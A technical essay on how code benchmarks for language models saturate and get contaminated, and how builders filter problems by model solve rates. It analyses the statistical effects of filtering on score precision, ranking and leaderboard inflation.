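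Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose problems or answers the builders keep secret. Their slides list the benefit of private test sets among the myths that the study disproves, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support that claim. If private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the full sample, 48%, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. By this simple calculation, even finding no saturation among the private benchmarks would not have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

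Secrecy also serves another purpose. It makes contamination less likely, and the study did not test whether it succeeds at that.

Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not clearly more resistant to saturation than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age, although the groups' ages still differ enough to leave some doubt.

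All these results depend on leaderboards, which tend to go out of date once people lose interest in a benchmark. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) notes that developers have generally stopped publishing scores on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, because recent models score at or near the ceiling on both. The study behind these results also contains data errors, such as a table that lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which has 198.

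### LiveCodeBench in 2026

LiveCodeBench is now close to saturated for the best models, though scores vary depending on who runs it. *BenchEvolver* (2026) reports that frontier models score above 99% on the newest easy problems and above 90% on average across difficulty levels. On the Vals AI leaderboard of 1 September 2026, only Claude Fable 5.1 scores above 90%, at 90.52%. Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 follow, and Gemini 3.7 Flash is fifth with 88.65%.

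The gap between first and fifth is 1.9 points, which on 1,055 problems gives an S of 0.94 with α = 0.5 and 0.14 with α = 1. R is 1.41 even with α = 1, so chance could explain the whole gap. Lower down, GPT 5 Mini (86.61%) ranks 14 places above the newer and much more expensive GPT 5.5 (85.30%), but chance could also explain that difference.

Differences in set-up can change scores by more than these gaps. Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 91.7%, the highest score on its LiveCodeBench leaderboard, while Vals AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 86.4%. The two companies' scores for Gemini 3 Flash are also about five points apart. They may use different problems, prompts or reasoning settings. Five points is roughly the distance between first and 35th place on the Vals AI leaderboard, so comparisons of close scores from different evaluators are unreliable. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report*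 (2026) nevertheless compares its own LiveCodeBench results with Vals AI's scores for other models.

Like the easy problems, most of the harder ones are now saturated. *BenchEvolver* examined 80 hard problems from version 6 and classed 57 as already saturated for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models' scores still differed on those problems. On 43 of the 57, GPT-5.5 scored 97.1% and Qwen 3.7 Max scored 74.4%.

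Saturation depends on which models are being compared. LiveCodeBench can no longer rank the top models, but its scores on the Vals AI leaderboard range from 9.9% to 90.5%, so the developer of a small model can still use it to tell whether a new version is better than the last.

Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its main index in January 2026 and has since retired it from active reporting, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. VentureBeat described the January change as a response to benchmarks that leading models had already mastered.

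### One without the other

A benchmark can be contaminated long before it is saturated. Zhang and Stadie estimate that GPT-4o was already gaining from exposure to LiveCodeBench when it solved fewer than half of the problems. In a more recent case, Claude Opus 4.5 took the lead on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025 with 80.9%, according to VentureBeat. About a fifth of the tasks were still unsolved, though faulty tests may have made some of them impossible to pass. Three months later, OpenAI published evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models could recall parts of the benchmark.

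A benchmark can also be saturated without being contaminated. If a contest organiser wrote 200 new problems as simple as "Short Sort" and kept them secret, current models would very probably solve nearly all of them, so the set would be useless for ranking those models. Clear examples among real code benchmarks are harder to find, because a set that has been public long enough to attract many scores has usually had time to enter training data too.

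Contamination can also hide saturation. Suppose two equally capable models would both score 90%, but one has seen some of the problems and scores 95%. The benchmark then appears to still separate them, and S falls. A low S therefore doesn't prove that differences in score reflect differences in ability.

Contamination and saturation need different fixes. New problems of the same difficulty would remove the contamination from LiveCodeBench, but the best models would probably still be tied near the maximum score. Keeping only its hardest problems could separate those models again, but they may have seen those problems in training.

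## How builders filter problems by solve rate

A builder who wants a harder benchmark has to decide which problems are hard. Contest labels and ratings describe difficulty for people, so many builders measure difficulty for models directly. They use a *solve-rate filter*, a rule that keeps or drops a problem according to how often chosen models, called the *filter models*, solve it. The share of problems the filter keeps is its *retention*.

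### The choices in a filter

Every filter starts from a pool of candidate problems, such as an existing benchmark, a site's archive or a batch written by a model. The share of problems that a filter keeps depends on the pool as much as on the filter's rule. A filter that uses current models would drop nearly everything in a pool of problems like "Short Sort", but it might keep most of a pool from elite contests.

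The filter models determine which problems count as easy. A strong model removes more problems than a weak one, which reliably solves only the simplest, but it usually costs more to run. In *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, Willison reports that one run of the model over 225 problems in February 2025 cost $36.83, or about 16 cents a problem. At that price, ten attempts at each of 4,000 problems would cost about $6,500.

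A builder with several filter models must also combine their results, either by counting the models that solve a problem or by averaging their solve rates. The two methods can give different results. Suppose six of eight models always solve a problem and the other two never do. The average solve rate is 75%, so a builder who keeps problems with an average of 75% or less would keep this one, but a builder who keeps only problems that fewer than half of the models solve would drop it.

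The builder also chooses the number of attempts per problem, which determines how fine the solve rates are.

The upper threshold is the highest solve rate at which a problem stays in the benchmark. Some builders also set a lower threshold, because a problem that every model fails may be broken.

The builder can score models on the same attempts used to choose the problems or on *fresh attempts* made after filtering. Reusing the old attempts saves money but tends to understate the ability of the models used for filtering, because a problem can enter the benchmark after an unlucky run of failures, and those failures then count in the score.

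Researchers sometimes filter whole groups of problems by solve rate. In a training experiment, *BenchEvolver* tested a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on the 80 hard problems in LiveCodeBench version 6 and the 96 easy ones in LiveCodeBench Pro. It left out the other difficulty classes because the model solved either nearly all of their problems or too few for a useful comparison. Filtering by class takes little effort, but each class still contains some problems that are too easy or too hard.

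### Dropping what a modest model always solves

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) filtered out only the easiest problems when building *AutoCodeBench*. The team, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, wanted difficult problems in 20 programming languages without having people write them. They had DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, turn code from public repositories into self-contained solutions and write test inputs. They ran the solutions on those inputs to get the expected outputs, then had DeepSeek-V3 write a problem statement to match each solution and its tests.

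Chou and colleagues filtered problems with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a code model they describe as moderately capable. The model made ten attempts at each problem, and they dropped a problem only if all ten succeeded. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked each problem's tests against its statement for faults such as mismatched function names or requirements missing from the statement. Finally, the team sampled from different task categories to keep the benchmark varied. The finished set has 3,920 problems.

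Although the rule is mild, the filter model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, failed all ten attempts on 2,428 of the surviving problems (62%). Chou and colleagues classify these as hard, the 846 problems it solved one to five times as medium, and the 646 it solved more than five times as easy.

Those labels are a poor guide to difficulty for stronger models. Claude Opus 4, with reasoning on, solved 52.4% of the benchmark, or about 2,050 problems. Only 1,492 problems are easy or medium, so it must have solved at least about 560 of the "hard" ones. A modest filter model is cheap to run and leaves a large benchmark, but the best models may already routinely solve some of the problems it always fails.

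### Counting the models that succeed

Paul Gauthier maintains a benchmark for Aider, a tool that lets programmers edit code with a language model. The benchmark's problems come from Exercism, a site where people learn to program. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the set has 225 of the site's most challenging problems, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust.

Aider Polyglot kept a problem if no more than three of seven top coding models of the time solved it, according to LLM Stats' leaderboard page *Aider-Polyglot Edit*. The aim was for top models to score between 5% and 50%.

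This rule counts each model once per problem, so a lucky solve counts the same as a reliable one. It also limits the seven models' average score to three sevenths, or 43%, on the results used to choose the problems. A single model could still have solved every problem in the set if enough of the others failed.

Epoch AI explains that a model that fails a problem on this benchmark sees the test errors and can try once more, and that the main score counts every problem solved by the end of the second try. A model's score is therefore at least as high as its pass@1 score would be.

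The top scores soon rose above the intended range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64.9% in February 2025, as Willison reports, and GPT-5 later reached 88.0%, according to a copy of Aider's leaderboard on Steel.dev. Contamination may explain part of the rise, because Exercism is a public site, but the newer models are also much stronger. A filter sets a benchmark's difficulty for the models of its time, so the builder has to run it again on a new or larger pool of problems to keep the benchmark difficult for later models.

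### Keeping a fixed share of the pool

A builder can also rank problems by difficulty and keep a set share of them. *CL4SE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark that measures how much models improve at software tasks when the prompt includes extra material, such as worked examples with explanations.

Hu and colleagues collected LeetCode problems and had a model write more than ten tests for each, which people then checked and corrected. This left 2,083 usable problems. They had Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, attempt each problem ten times. They then sorted the problems by average pass rate and took the top 30% as their test set.

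The "top 30%" are the hardest problems in the pool, because the builders sorted problems from Qwen3-32B's lowest pass rate to its highest. These 636 problems became the test set, and the other 1,447 became a training set. The builders explain that they wanted to exclude problems with high pass rates from the test set.

With a ranking, the builder sets the benchmark's size in advance but not its difficulty. If Qwen3-32B had solved the same 90% of the pool on every attempt, two thirds of the test set would have been problems it never failed. With a threshold, the builder controls the difficulty but learns the size only after running the models.

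Ties are a practical weakness of ranking problems by solve rate. Ten attempts per problem allow only eleven different solve rates, so in a pool of 2,083 problems, a cut-off at 30% of the ranking very probably falls among problems with the same rate. The choice between those problems is then arbitrary.

In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues set the models to give the same output each time. If they also used that setting for the filter, the ten attempts would have added little information beyond the first.

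LeetCode's own labels agree only loosely with the ranking.

| LeetCode label | Problems in the pool | Kept for the test set | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 212 | 101 | 48% |
| Medium | 1,178 | 401 | 34% |
| Easy | 693 | 134 | 19% |

The filter kept a larger share of the problems labeled as harder, but it still dropped more than half of the "hard" ones and kept 134 "easy" ones. Hu and colleagues suspect that many of the hard problems the model solved are classic exam and job interview questions, which appear often in training data. If they are right, the filter also removed some contaminated problems. But the same pattern would appear if people and models found different things difficult. Running the date test on Qwen3-32B would help distinguish between these explanations.

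### Rewriting the problems that models solve

Researchers at Berkeley and Tsinghua University built LiveCodeBench-Plus, a set of 91 problems, by filtering and rewriting problems from version 6 of LiveCodeBench. *BenchEvolver* describes the process.

The researchers began with 52 medium and 80 hard problems and looked for those that current models had mastered. They used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash to filter the medium problems, and the stronger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to filter the hard ones. They left out Claude models, which scored slightly lower, because including them might have produced problems that exploit Claude's particular weaknesses.

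The paper classes 31 of the 52 medium problems and 57 of the 80 hard ones as saturated, meaning that the filter models solve them nearly every time. Akhtar and colleagues instead apply the term to a whole benchmark.

An ordinary filter would have dropped these 88 problems, but the researchers had models turn them into harder problems. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the medium problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the hard ones. Each model first changed the reference solution so that the original method no longer worked, then wrote a statement and test inputs for the new solution. The expected outputs came from running that solution.

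Starting with the solution seems to work better than starting with the statement. In a trial on 65 LiveCodeBench problems with GPT-5.4-mini as the writer, the full method, which starts with the solution, produced an acceptable harder version of 45 problems, compared with 29 when the model wrote the statement first. Claude Opus 4.7 judged valid 97.7% of the accepted versions from the full method and 79.3% of those from the statement-first method.

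The problem "Copy Arrays" shows how a small change can require a different algorithm. It gives a list of numbers and an allowed range for each position. The program must count the lists that stay within those ranges and have the same differences between neighbours as the original. Every such list is the original with the same number d added to every entry. Each position allows an unbroken range of values for d, so the program only has to count the values that all the ranges share. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with the ranges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, d can be 0 or 1, so the answer is 2.

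The rewritten version replaces differences with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The unknown is now x, the first number in the new list, and each position limits the XOR of x and a fixed number. The allowed values of x may have gaps. For example, if x XOR 2 must be 1 or 2, x can be 0 or 3 but nothing in between. The program can no longer find the possible values of x by intersecting simple ranges and has to work them out bit by bit. According to the project page for *BenchEvolver*, models solved the original in eight of eight attempts and the new version in four of eight.

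A rewritten problem could also be rewritten again. In "Uniqueness", the solver must find the person with the largest value that nobody else shares. In the first rewrite, the solver must do the same for many different stretches of a list, and in the second, for paths through a tree. The researchers allowed up to ten rounds of rewriting and up to three accepted versions for each original.

Each new problem had to pass a consistency check before the researchers measured its difficulty. A model wrote a simple, slow solver from the problem statement alone, and a model also worked out the sample outputs directly from the statement. If the results disagreed with the reference solution, the system tried up to three repairs and rejected the problem if they failed. Each filter model then made four attempts at every problem that passed. The researchers accepted a new version only if it was at least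 one level harder than the original on a scale derived from solve rates and a model acting as judge found no artificial difficulty, such as ambiguous wording.

This produced 90 new problems: 35 from 23 of the medium originals and 55 from 43 of the hard ones. The process found no acceptable harder version of any of the other 22 saturated problems.

### From 90 new problems to a benchmark of 91

The 90 new problems then went through human review and another solve-rate filter. Reviewers rated each problem's quality and novelty by the standards of programming olympiads, and the researchers required at least 3 points out of 5. They also increased the number of filter models to eight and gave each model four attempts at each problem. A problem's average solve rate had to be between 5% and 75%, or 2 to 24 successes in 32 attempts.

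Filtering kept 64 of the 90 problems, with 20 of the 35 from medium originals and 44 of the 55 from hard ones surviving. The 75% ceiling probably explains much of this difference, because the eight models averaged 69.6% on the 35 problems from medium originals and 45.7% on the 55 from hard ones.

Finally, the researchers added 27 original LiveCodeBench problems that the eight models solved no more than 75% of the time. The paper mentions only this upper limit for the originals, while the project page says every problem in the benchmark passed the quality and difficulty checks. If the originals had no lower limit, some may be problems that no model solves.

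The published scores cover the same eight models.

| Model | Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% |

The gap between first and fifth on LiveCodeBench-Plus is 15.1 points, compared with 1.9 on the Vals AI leaderboard for LiveCodeBench. The two leaderboards cover different models, so the comparison is rough, but LiveCodeBench-Plus clearly spreads strong models further apart. It is less useful for ranking models with similar scores, since GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about three problems.

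The test settings also affect the models' ranking. To limit cost and waiting time, the researchers ran the GPT models at medium reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at high effort and the Gemini models at adaptive effort, with a limit of ten minutes per request. GPT-5.5 might score higher with more reasoning.

The scores probably also come from the attempts used to filter the problems. Filtering and scoring both used the same eight models, with four attempts each, and *BenchEvolver* doesn't describe a second round of attempts. Fresh attempts would probably give somewhat higher scores.

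### The rules compared

| Benchmark | Filter models | Attempts per problem | Condition for keeping a problem | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 10 | At least one attempt fails | 74.9% of the Python pool |
| Aider polyglot | 7 top coding models | One verdict per model | At most 3 models solve it | 225 problems kept |
| CL4SE | Qwen3-32B | 10 | Among the hardest 30% | 636 of 2,083 (31%) |
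| LiveCodeBench-Plus, rewritten problems | 8 models | 32 (4 per model) | Average solve rate of 5–75%, and quality of at least 3 out of 5 | 64 of 90 (71%) |
| LiveCodeBench-Plus, original problems | The same 8 models | 32 (4 per model) | Average solve rate of at most 75% | 27 problems kept |

A benchmark can retain a high share of its problems after filtering and still be hard. AutoCodeBench and the rewritten part of LiveCodeBench-Plus retained similar percentages of their problems, but AutoCodeBench's filter removed only problems that a modest model always solved. The 90 rewritten problems had already passed one difficulty test against much stronger models before the final filter.

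Reusing attempts is less of a concern for CL4SE than for LiveCodeBench-Plus. Hu and colleagues filtered with Qwen3-32B and then tested five other models, so none of the published scores includes an attempt that helped choose the problems. But two of the five are Qwen models and may share some of the filter model's weaknesses.

### Dropping problems and altering them

LiveCodeBench-Plus drops some easy problems and alters others. Dropping problems doesn't change the statements, tests, release dates or difficulty ratings of those that remain. An evaluator with earlier results for each problem can therefore calculate a model's score on the smaller set without running the model again. But filtering can only make a benchmark smaller. If the 27 original problems in LiveCodeBench-Plus are the only ones of the 132 medium and hard problems that met the solve-rate ceiling, filtering alone would have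 kept about one in five.

Altering problems can preserve a benchmark's size, and rewritten problems make up 70% of LiveCodeBench-Plus. Each rewritten problem needs a new solution, new tests and a new review, because the original's history no longer applies. The original's model scores and human ratings don't apply either.

The rewritten problems also test a different mix of skills. Six expert competitive programmers reviewed 207 of them alongside the originals, without knowing which were which. The median estimated Codeforces rating rose from 1125 for the originals to 2100 for the new versions. Search and simulation made up 32.7% of the methods required by the originals, while the new problems more often required advanced data structures. The number of algorithm categories rose from 19 to 30.

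The reviewers also rated the new statements clearer, at 4.83 out of 5 compared with 4.45, so confusing wording is unlikely to explain the extra difficulty. A lower score on the new problems reflects different content as well as greater difficulty, so the old and new problems do not measure the same skills.

Dropping problems and altering them also affect contamination differently. Current models may have seen the 27 originals in training. The rewritten problems first appeared in 2026, after GPT-5.5's training cutoff, although GPT-5.5 may have seen the problems they were made from. The rewritten problems are now public too, so later models may train on them.

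## What filtering does to size, difficulty and precision

Filtering makes a benchmark smaller and usually lowers its scores. Neither change guarantees that the benchmark will separate models any better.

### Dropping problems that every model solved

Suppose several models attempt the same 200 problems once each, and every model solves the same 150. Model A solves 190 in total and Model B solves 186, so they score 95% and 93%. If the benchmark's builder removes the 150 problems that every model solved, A has solved 40 of the remaining 50 and B has solved 36, so their scores fall to 80% and 72%.

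The ranking can't change, because every model loses the same 150 successes. The gap grows from 2 points to 8, but A is still only four problems ahead. In general, cutting N problems to M in this way multiplies every gap in points by N/M. Dropping problems that every model failed also preserves the ranking, since no model loses a success.

The table shows the HumanEval scores of the six models that Sharifloo and colleagues tested, with and without the 113 problems that all six solved.

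| Model | Problems failed | Score on all 164 | Score on the other 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7 | 95.7% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 91.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 84.8% | 51.0% |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 28 | 82.9% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 80.5% | 37.3% |

The scores span 18 points on the full set and 59 on the smaller one, but Claude Sonnet 4 solves 30 more problems than Llama 3.3 70B on both.

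A statistical test gains nothing from the wider gap either. When two models attempt the same problems, the natural choice is a paired test, which compares them problem by problem. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes a simple one called the sign test. It ignores every problem on which the two models agree and checks how unevenly the rest split:

z = (W_A − W_B) / √(W_A + W_B)

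W_A is the number of problems that only Model A solved, and W_B the number that only Model B solved. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, in either direction. If A alone solved 10 of the 200 problems and B alone solved 6, z is 4/√16, or 1. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 45% of the time, so A's lead could easily be luck. The formula doesn't use the 150 shared successes, so removing them leaves z at 1.

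The standard error of the gap grows almost exactly as fast as the gap, from 2.0 points to 7.9. A reader who looks only at the gap will mistakenly think the smaller benchmark separates the models more reliably. If A and B were the first and fifth models, the saturation index would fall from 0.95 to 0.88 at its default setting, which would encourage that mistake even though filtering had added no new information about either model.

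Filtering does make the benchmark cheaper to run. Running 50 problems costs roughly a quarter as much as running 200, and the builder can spend the savings on more attempts at each remaining problem.

The order is guaranteed to stay the same only for the models in the comparison. Suppose a new Model C fails 10 of the 150 dropped problems but solves 45 of the other 50. It solves 185 problems on the full benchmark and comes third, behind A and B, but on the filtered benchmark it scores 90% and comes first.

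### Keeping problems after repeated failures

In the examples so far, the builder drops problems based on existing results, and nobody runs the models again. When a builder filters using new attempts, luck affects which problems remain.

Take a strict rule that keeps a problem only if the filter model fails all of k attempts. If the model's solve rate on the problem is p, it fails one attempt with probability 1 − p. It fails all k with probability (1 − p)^k, provided the attempts are independent. Averaging over the pool gives the expected retention:

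retention = E[(1 − p)^k]

E[…] stands for the average over all problems in the pool. The chance that a problem survives the filter and that the model then solves it on a fresh attempt is p(1 − p)^k. Dividing the average of that by the retention gives the pass@1 to expect on the surviving problems:

fresh score = E[p(1 − p)^k] / E[(1 − p)^k]

The effect of filtering depends heavily on how solve rates vary within the pool. If a model has a 90% solve rate on every problem, dropping the problems it solves in one attempt removes about nine tenths of the pool but makes the benchmark no harder, because the model still has a 90% solve rate on the remaining problems. If the model instead always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the other 10%, the same filter again keeps 10% of the pool, but the model solves none of the remaining problems on a fresh attempt.

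### Two pools with the same average

Real pools lie between these extremes, and the Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe their solve rates. It is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Most solve rates are close to the mean when a + b is large, and close to 0% or 100% when it is small.

The Beta distribution makes the formulas simple, because each failure adds 1 to b. Among problems that have survived k failures, the solve rates follow a Beta(a, b + k) distribution, so

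fresh score = a / (a + b + k)

retention = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses the same updating rule for a different purpose. It fits a Beta distribution to a model's results on 57 problems, then estimates how likely further attempts are to solve each problem.

The table compares two pools, each with a mean solve rate of 90%. In the clustered pool, the model solves most problems most of the time. In the split pool, it solves most problems nearly every time but has serious trouble with a few.

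| | Clustered pool, Beta(9, 1) | Split pool, Beta(0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a solve rate above 99% | 9% | 62% |
| Problems with a solve rate below 50% | 0.2% | 8% |
| Retention after one failure | 10% | 10% |
| Fresh score after one failure | 82% | 45% |
| Retention after four failures | 0.14% | 3.0% |
| Fresh score after four failures | 64% | 18% |

A builder who starts with 1,000 problems and requires four failures would get about 30 hard problems from the split pool. The clustered pool would yield only one or two problems, and the model would probably solve them on the next attempt. Few problems in that pool are hard, so nearly all that pass the filter are ones the model failed by chance.

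Requiring more failures always makes the remaining problems harder, but how much it shrinks the set depends on the pool. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how many problems a model solves at least once as the number of attempts grows. Their mathematics implies that, in a Beta pool, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−a) for large k. In the split pool, where a is 0.9, going from four failures to eight roughly halves retention, from 3.0% to 1.6%, and lowers the fresh score from 18% to 10%. In the clustered pool, where a is 9, the same change cuts retention from 0.14% to 0.004%, or one problem in about 24,000, and the fresh score after eight failures is still 50%.

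With several filter models, the chance that a problem survives is the product of each model's chance of failing all its attempts. Adding models therefore shrinks the benchmark in much the same way as adding attempts, unless the models all fail the same problems.

### Regression to the mean

If a filter keeps only the problems a model failed, that model's score on the filtering attempts is zero by construction. Its score on new attempts at the same problems could be 45% or 82%. This is regression to the mean. When cases are selected for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next result tends to be closer to the average because the luck doesn't carry over.

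For this reason, a builder shouldn't calculate a model's published score from the same attempts used to filter the problems. The mistake is obvious when the filter forces the score to zero, but it is easy to miss under a milder rule, such as dropping only the problems that the model solves on every attempt.

| Pool | Attempts per problem | Retention | Score on the filtering attempts | Fresh score |
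|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 4 | 31% | 67.5% | 83.6% |
| Clustered | 10 | 53% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Split | 4 | 19% | 48.5% | 56.8% |
| Split | 10 | 26% | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Scores such as 67.5% and 48.5% look normal, so a reader could not tell from them alone that they are 16 and 8 points too low, respectively. Making more attempts reduces the error because a single unlucky failure has less effect on the average. Fresh attempts remove the error, and they take much less compute than the filtering did because they cover only the surviving problems.

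A lower threshold, such as the 5% minimum for the rewritten problems in LiveCodeBench-Plus, has the opposite effect. It drops some problems that the models failed through bad luck and keeps others that they solved through good luck, so solve rates calculated from the same attempts are slightly too high for the hardest remaining problems. The two errors may not cancel, and in a pool with many easy problems the upper threshold will usually matter more.

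### What real pools look like

A builder can't distinguish a clustered pool from a split one with one attempt per problem, because the model scores about 90% on both. Two attempts per problem are enough to see a difference, because the model would fail both attempts on 1.8% of the clustered pool and 5.5% of the split pool.

There is fairly good evidence that real benchmarks are closer to the split pool. Wang grouped models by accuracy and found that their success rates on individual questions fitted a Beta distribution well, with a = p and b = 1 − p, where p is the models' average accuracy. For models that average 90%, this is exactly the split pool. In such pools, the fresh score after k failures is p/(k + 1), so a single failure halves it.

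The real figures may be even more extreme. Wang found that a + b tends to be smaller for more accurate models, so their solve rates lie even closer to 0% and 100%. He also suggests that the fit would improve if questions that every model fails had a solve rate of exactly zero. Because he pooled the answers of several models within each group, differences between the models may have made the solve rates look less extreme than they are for a single model.

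The results that Sharifloo and colleagues published for four code benchmarks support the same conclusion. The benchmarks were HumanEval, 378 problems from MBPP, LiveCodeBench's 175 problems from early 2025, and BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 tasks that require external software libraries.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by all six models | Solved by some | Solved by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
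| HumanEval | 164 | 113 | 50 | 1 |
| MBPP | 378 | 318 | 58 | 2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 43 | 97 | 35 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 14 | 58 | 76 |

If all the problems in a benchmark were equally hard and each model had its overall success rate on every one, the six models would have about 80 solved HumanEval problems in common, but they actually have 113. The contrast is much stronger on LiveCodeBench, where they would have about three solved problems and about two failed ones in common, but actually have 43 and 35.

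Roughly fitting a Beta distribution to the mean and spread of these counts gives an a + b of about 2.1 for HumanEval, which is between the two example pools but much closer to the split one. At that value, requiring four failures would keep about 1.5% of a HumanEval-like pool and leave a fresh score of about 31%. The same fit gives about 1.05 for LiveCodeBench, very close to the value of 1 in Wang's rule. The calculation treats six different models as six attempts by one model, so the exact values are not very reliable. But the clustered pool, with an a + b of 10, is clearly a poor description of either benchmark.

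Strict filters find problems that are harder for the filter model, not just ones it failed by chance, but they leave very few. A benchmark builder who wants 100 problems left after filtering a pool like HumanEval would need to start with about 6,700 if the filter requires four failures.

### Standard errors after filtering

A smaller benchmark gives less precise scores. By the textbook formula, which counts every problem in full, a model that scores 90% on 175 problems with one attempt each has a standard error of 2.3 points. A model that scores 50% on 91 problems, the size of LiveCodeBench-Plus, has a standard error of 5.2 points. Having fewer problems explains only part of the increase, since a score of 90% on 91 problems would have a standard error of 3.1 points. The rest comes from the lower score, because results vary most when success and failure are equally likely.

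The gap between Models A and B grew along with its error, so these larger errors don't mean that every filter destroys information. A filter loses information when it drops problems that only one of the two compared models solved, because the sign test counts those problems. A filter based on a third model may remove them without anyone noticing.

Averaging several attempts at each problem recovers some of the lost precision. Wang separates the error into prediction noise, which comes from chance variation between attempts at the same problem, and data noise, which comes from the choice of problems. Averaging reduces only the prediction noise. In a pool that follows Wang's rule, the two contribute equal variance when the model makes a single attempt at each problem. For the model at 50% on 91 problems, four attempts at each would then lower the standard error from 5.2 points to 4.1, and no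 number of attempts could lower it below 3.7.

Paired comparisons are more precise because two models that attempt the same problems share much of the data noise. In Wang's example, two models that score about 50% on HumanEval must differ by about 11 points to meet the usual standard of significance, given one attempt per problem and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging over repeated attempts lowers that to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The last figure assumes that the models do similarly on individual problems, as models of similar accuracy often do.

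If solve rates on LiveCodeBench-Plus follow Wang's rule, GPT-5.5's 3.5-point lead there is smaller than the standard error of either model's score, even with four attempts per problem. Only a paired analysis of the per-problem results could show whether the lead is real.

Wang argues that a difficult benchmark needs the usual sample sizes once several models solve some of its tasks, because comparing the models is then an ordinary statistical problem. Some researchers seem to think that difficult benchmarks can be small, because nobody solves a very hard problem by guessing. Wang discusses this view for agent benchmarks, some of which have fewer than 100 tasks. He grants that a single success would be convincing if the task were a famous open problem, but a model would almost always fail such a task, and the evaluator would learn nothing from an expected failure. He suggests that evaluators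 who want small, hard sets will need to get more information from each attempt than a pass or fail, as a human interviewer does by following how a candidate reaches the answer.

### Luck at the top of the leaderboard

Small benchmarks also inflate the top model's score. That model ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the chosen problems happened to suit it, so it will probably score lower on a new sample of similar problems. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is another case of regression to the mean, this time after good luck instead of bad.

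Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 leaderboards, including several versions of SWE-bench. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's actual size. On SWE-bench Verified, where two systems tied for first at 79.2% in a February 2026 snapshot, they estimated the inflation at 0.9 points.

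That is small, but so are many increases in the top score. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The same resampling method put 13 of the leaderboard's 173 systems in a leading group whose members the benchmark couldn't reliably rank against each other.

The researchers also tested the effect directly by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's two scores differed by an average of 2.4 points across the 14 benchmarks, and by 0.7 points after the researchers applied their correction.

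When the top models are close in ability, the inflation is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks. Halving N multiplies the inflation by about 1.4, and it takes four times as many tasks to cut the inflation in half. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that about 630 tasks would keep the expected inflation to one point, and about 2,500 would keep it to half a point. If the same relationship held for a benchmark of 91 tasks, the leader's score would be about 2.6 points too high.

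This estimate assumes that the smaller benchmark is a random sample of the same kind of task, but a solve-rate filter doesn't choose tasks at random. If a builder halves a benchmark by dropping only problems that every model solves, the leader's lucky successes all remain and each counts for twice as many points, so the inflation doubles instead of growing by a factor of 1.4. The gaps between models also double, so the ranking is no less reliable. A random halving does make the ranking less reliable, because the effect of luck grows while the gaps stay about the same size.

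Inflation depends on how close the top models are as well as on the number of tasks. Xu and colleagues found the largest inflation, 3.9 points, on a set of 50 instruction-following tasks from LiveBench, where 19 of the 81 models were in the leading group. They found only 0.2 points on a customer-service benchmark with 114 tasks and one clear leader. A filter that leaves few problems therefore does the most damage when several strong models are nearly tied, which is often why the builder wanted a filter. The study's method treats each model's recorded answers as fixed and leaves out random variation between attempts, so the total inflation could be larger.

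### Difficulty and discrimination

A solve-rate filter selects difficult problems, but ranking models requires problems that discriminate, meaning that stronger models solve them more often than weaker ones. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) makes the same distinction for school tests, where a hard question does not necessarily separate students by proficiency.

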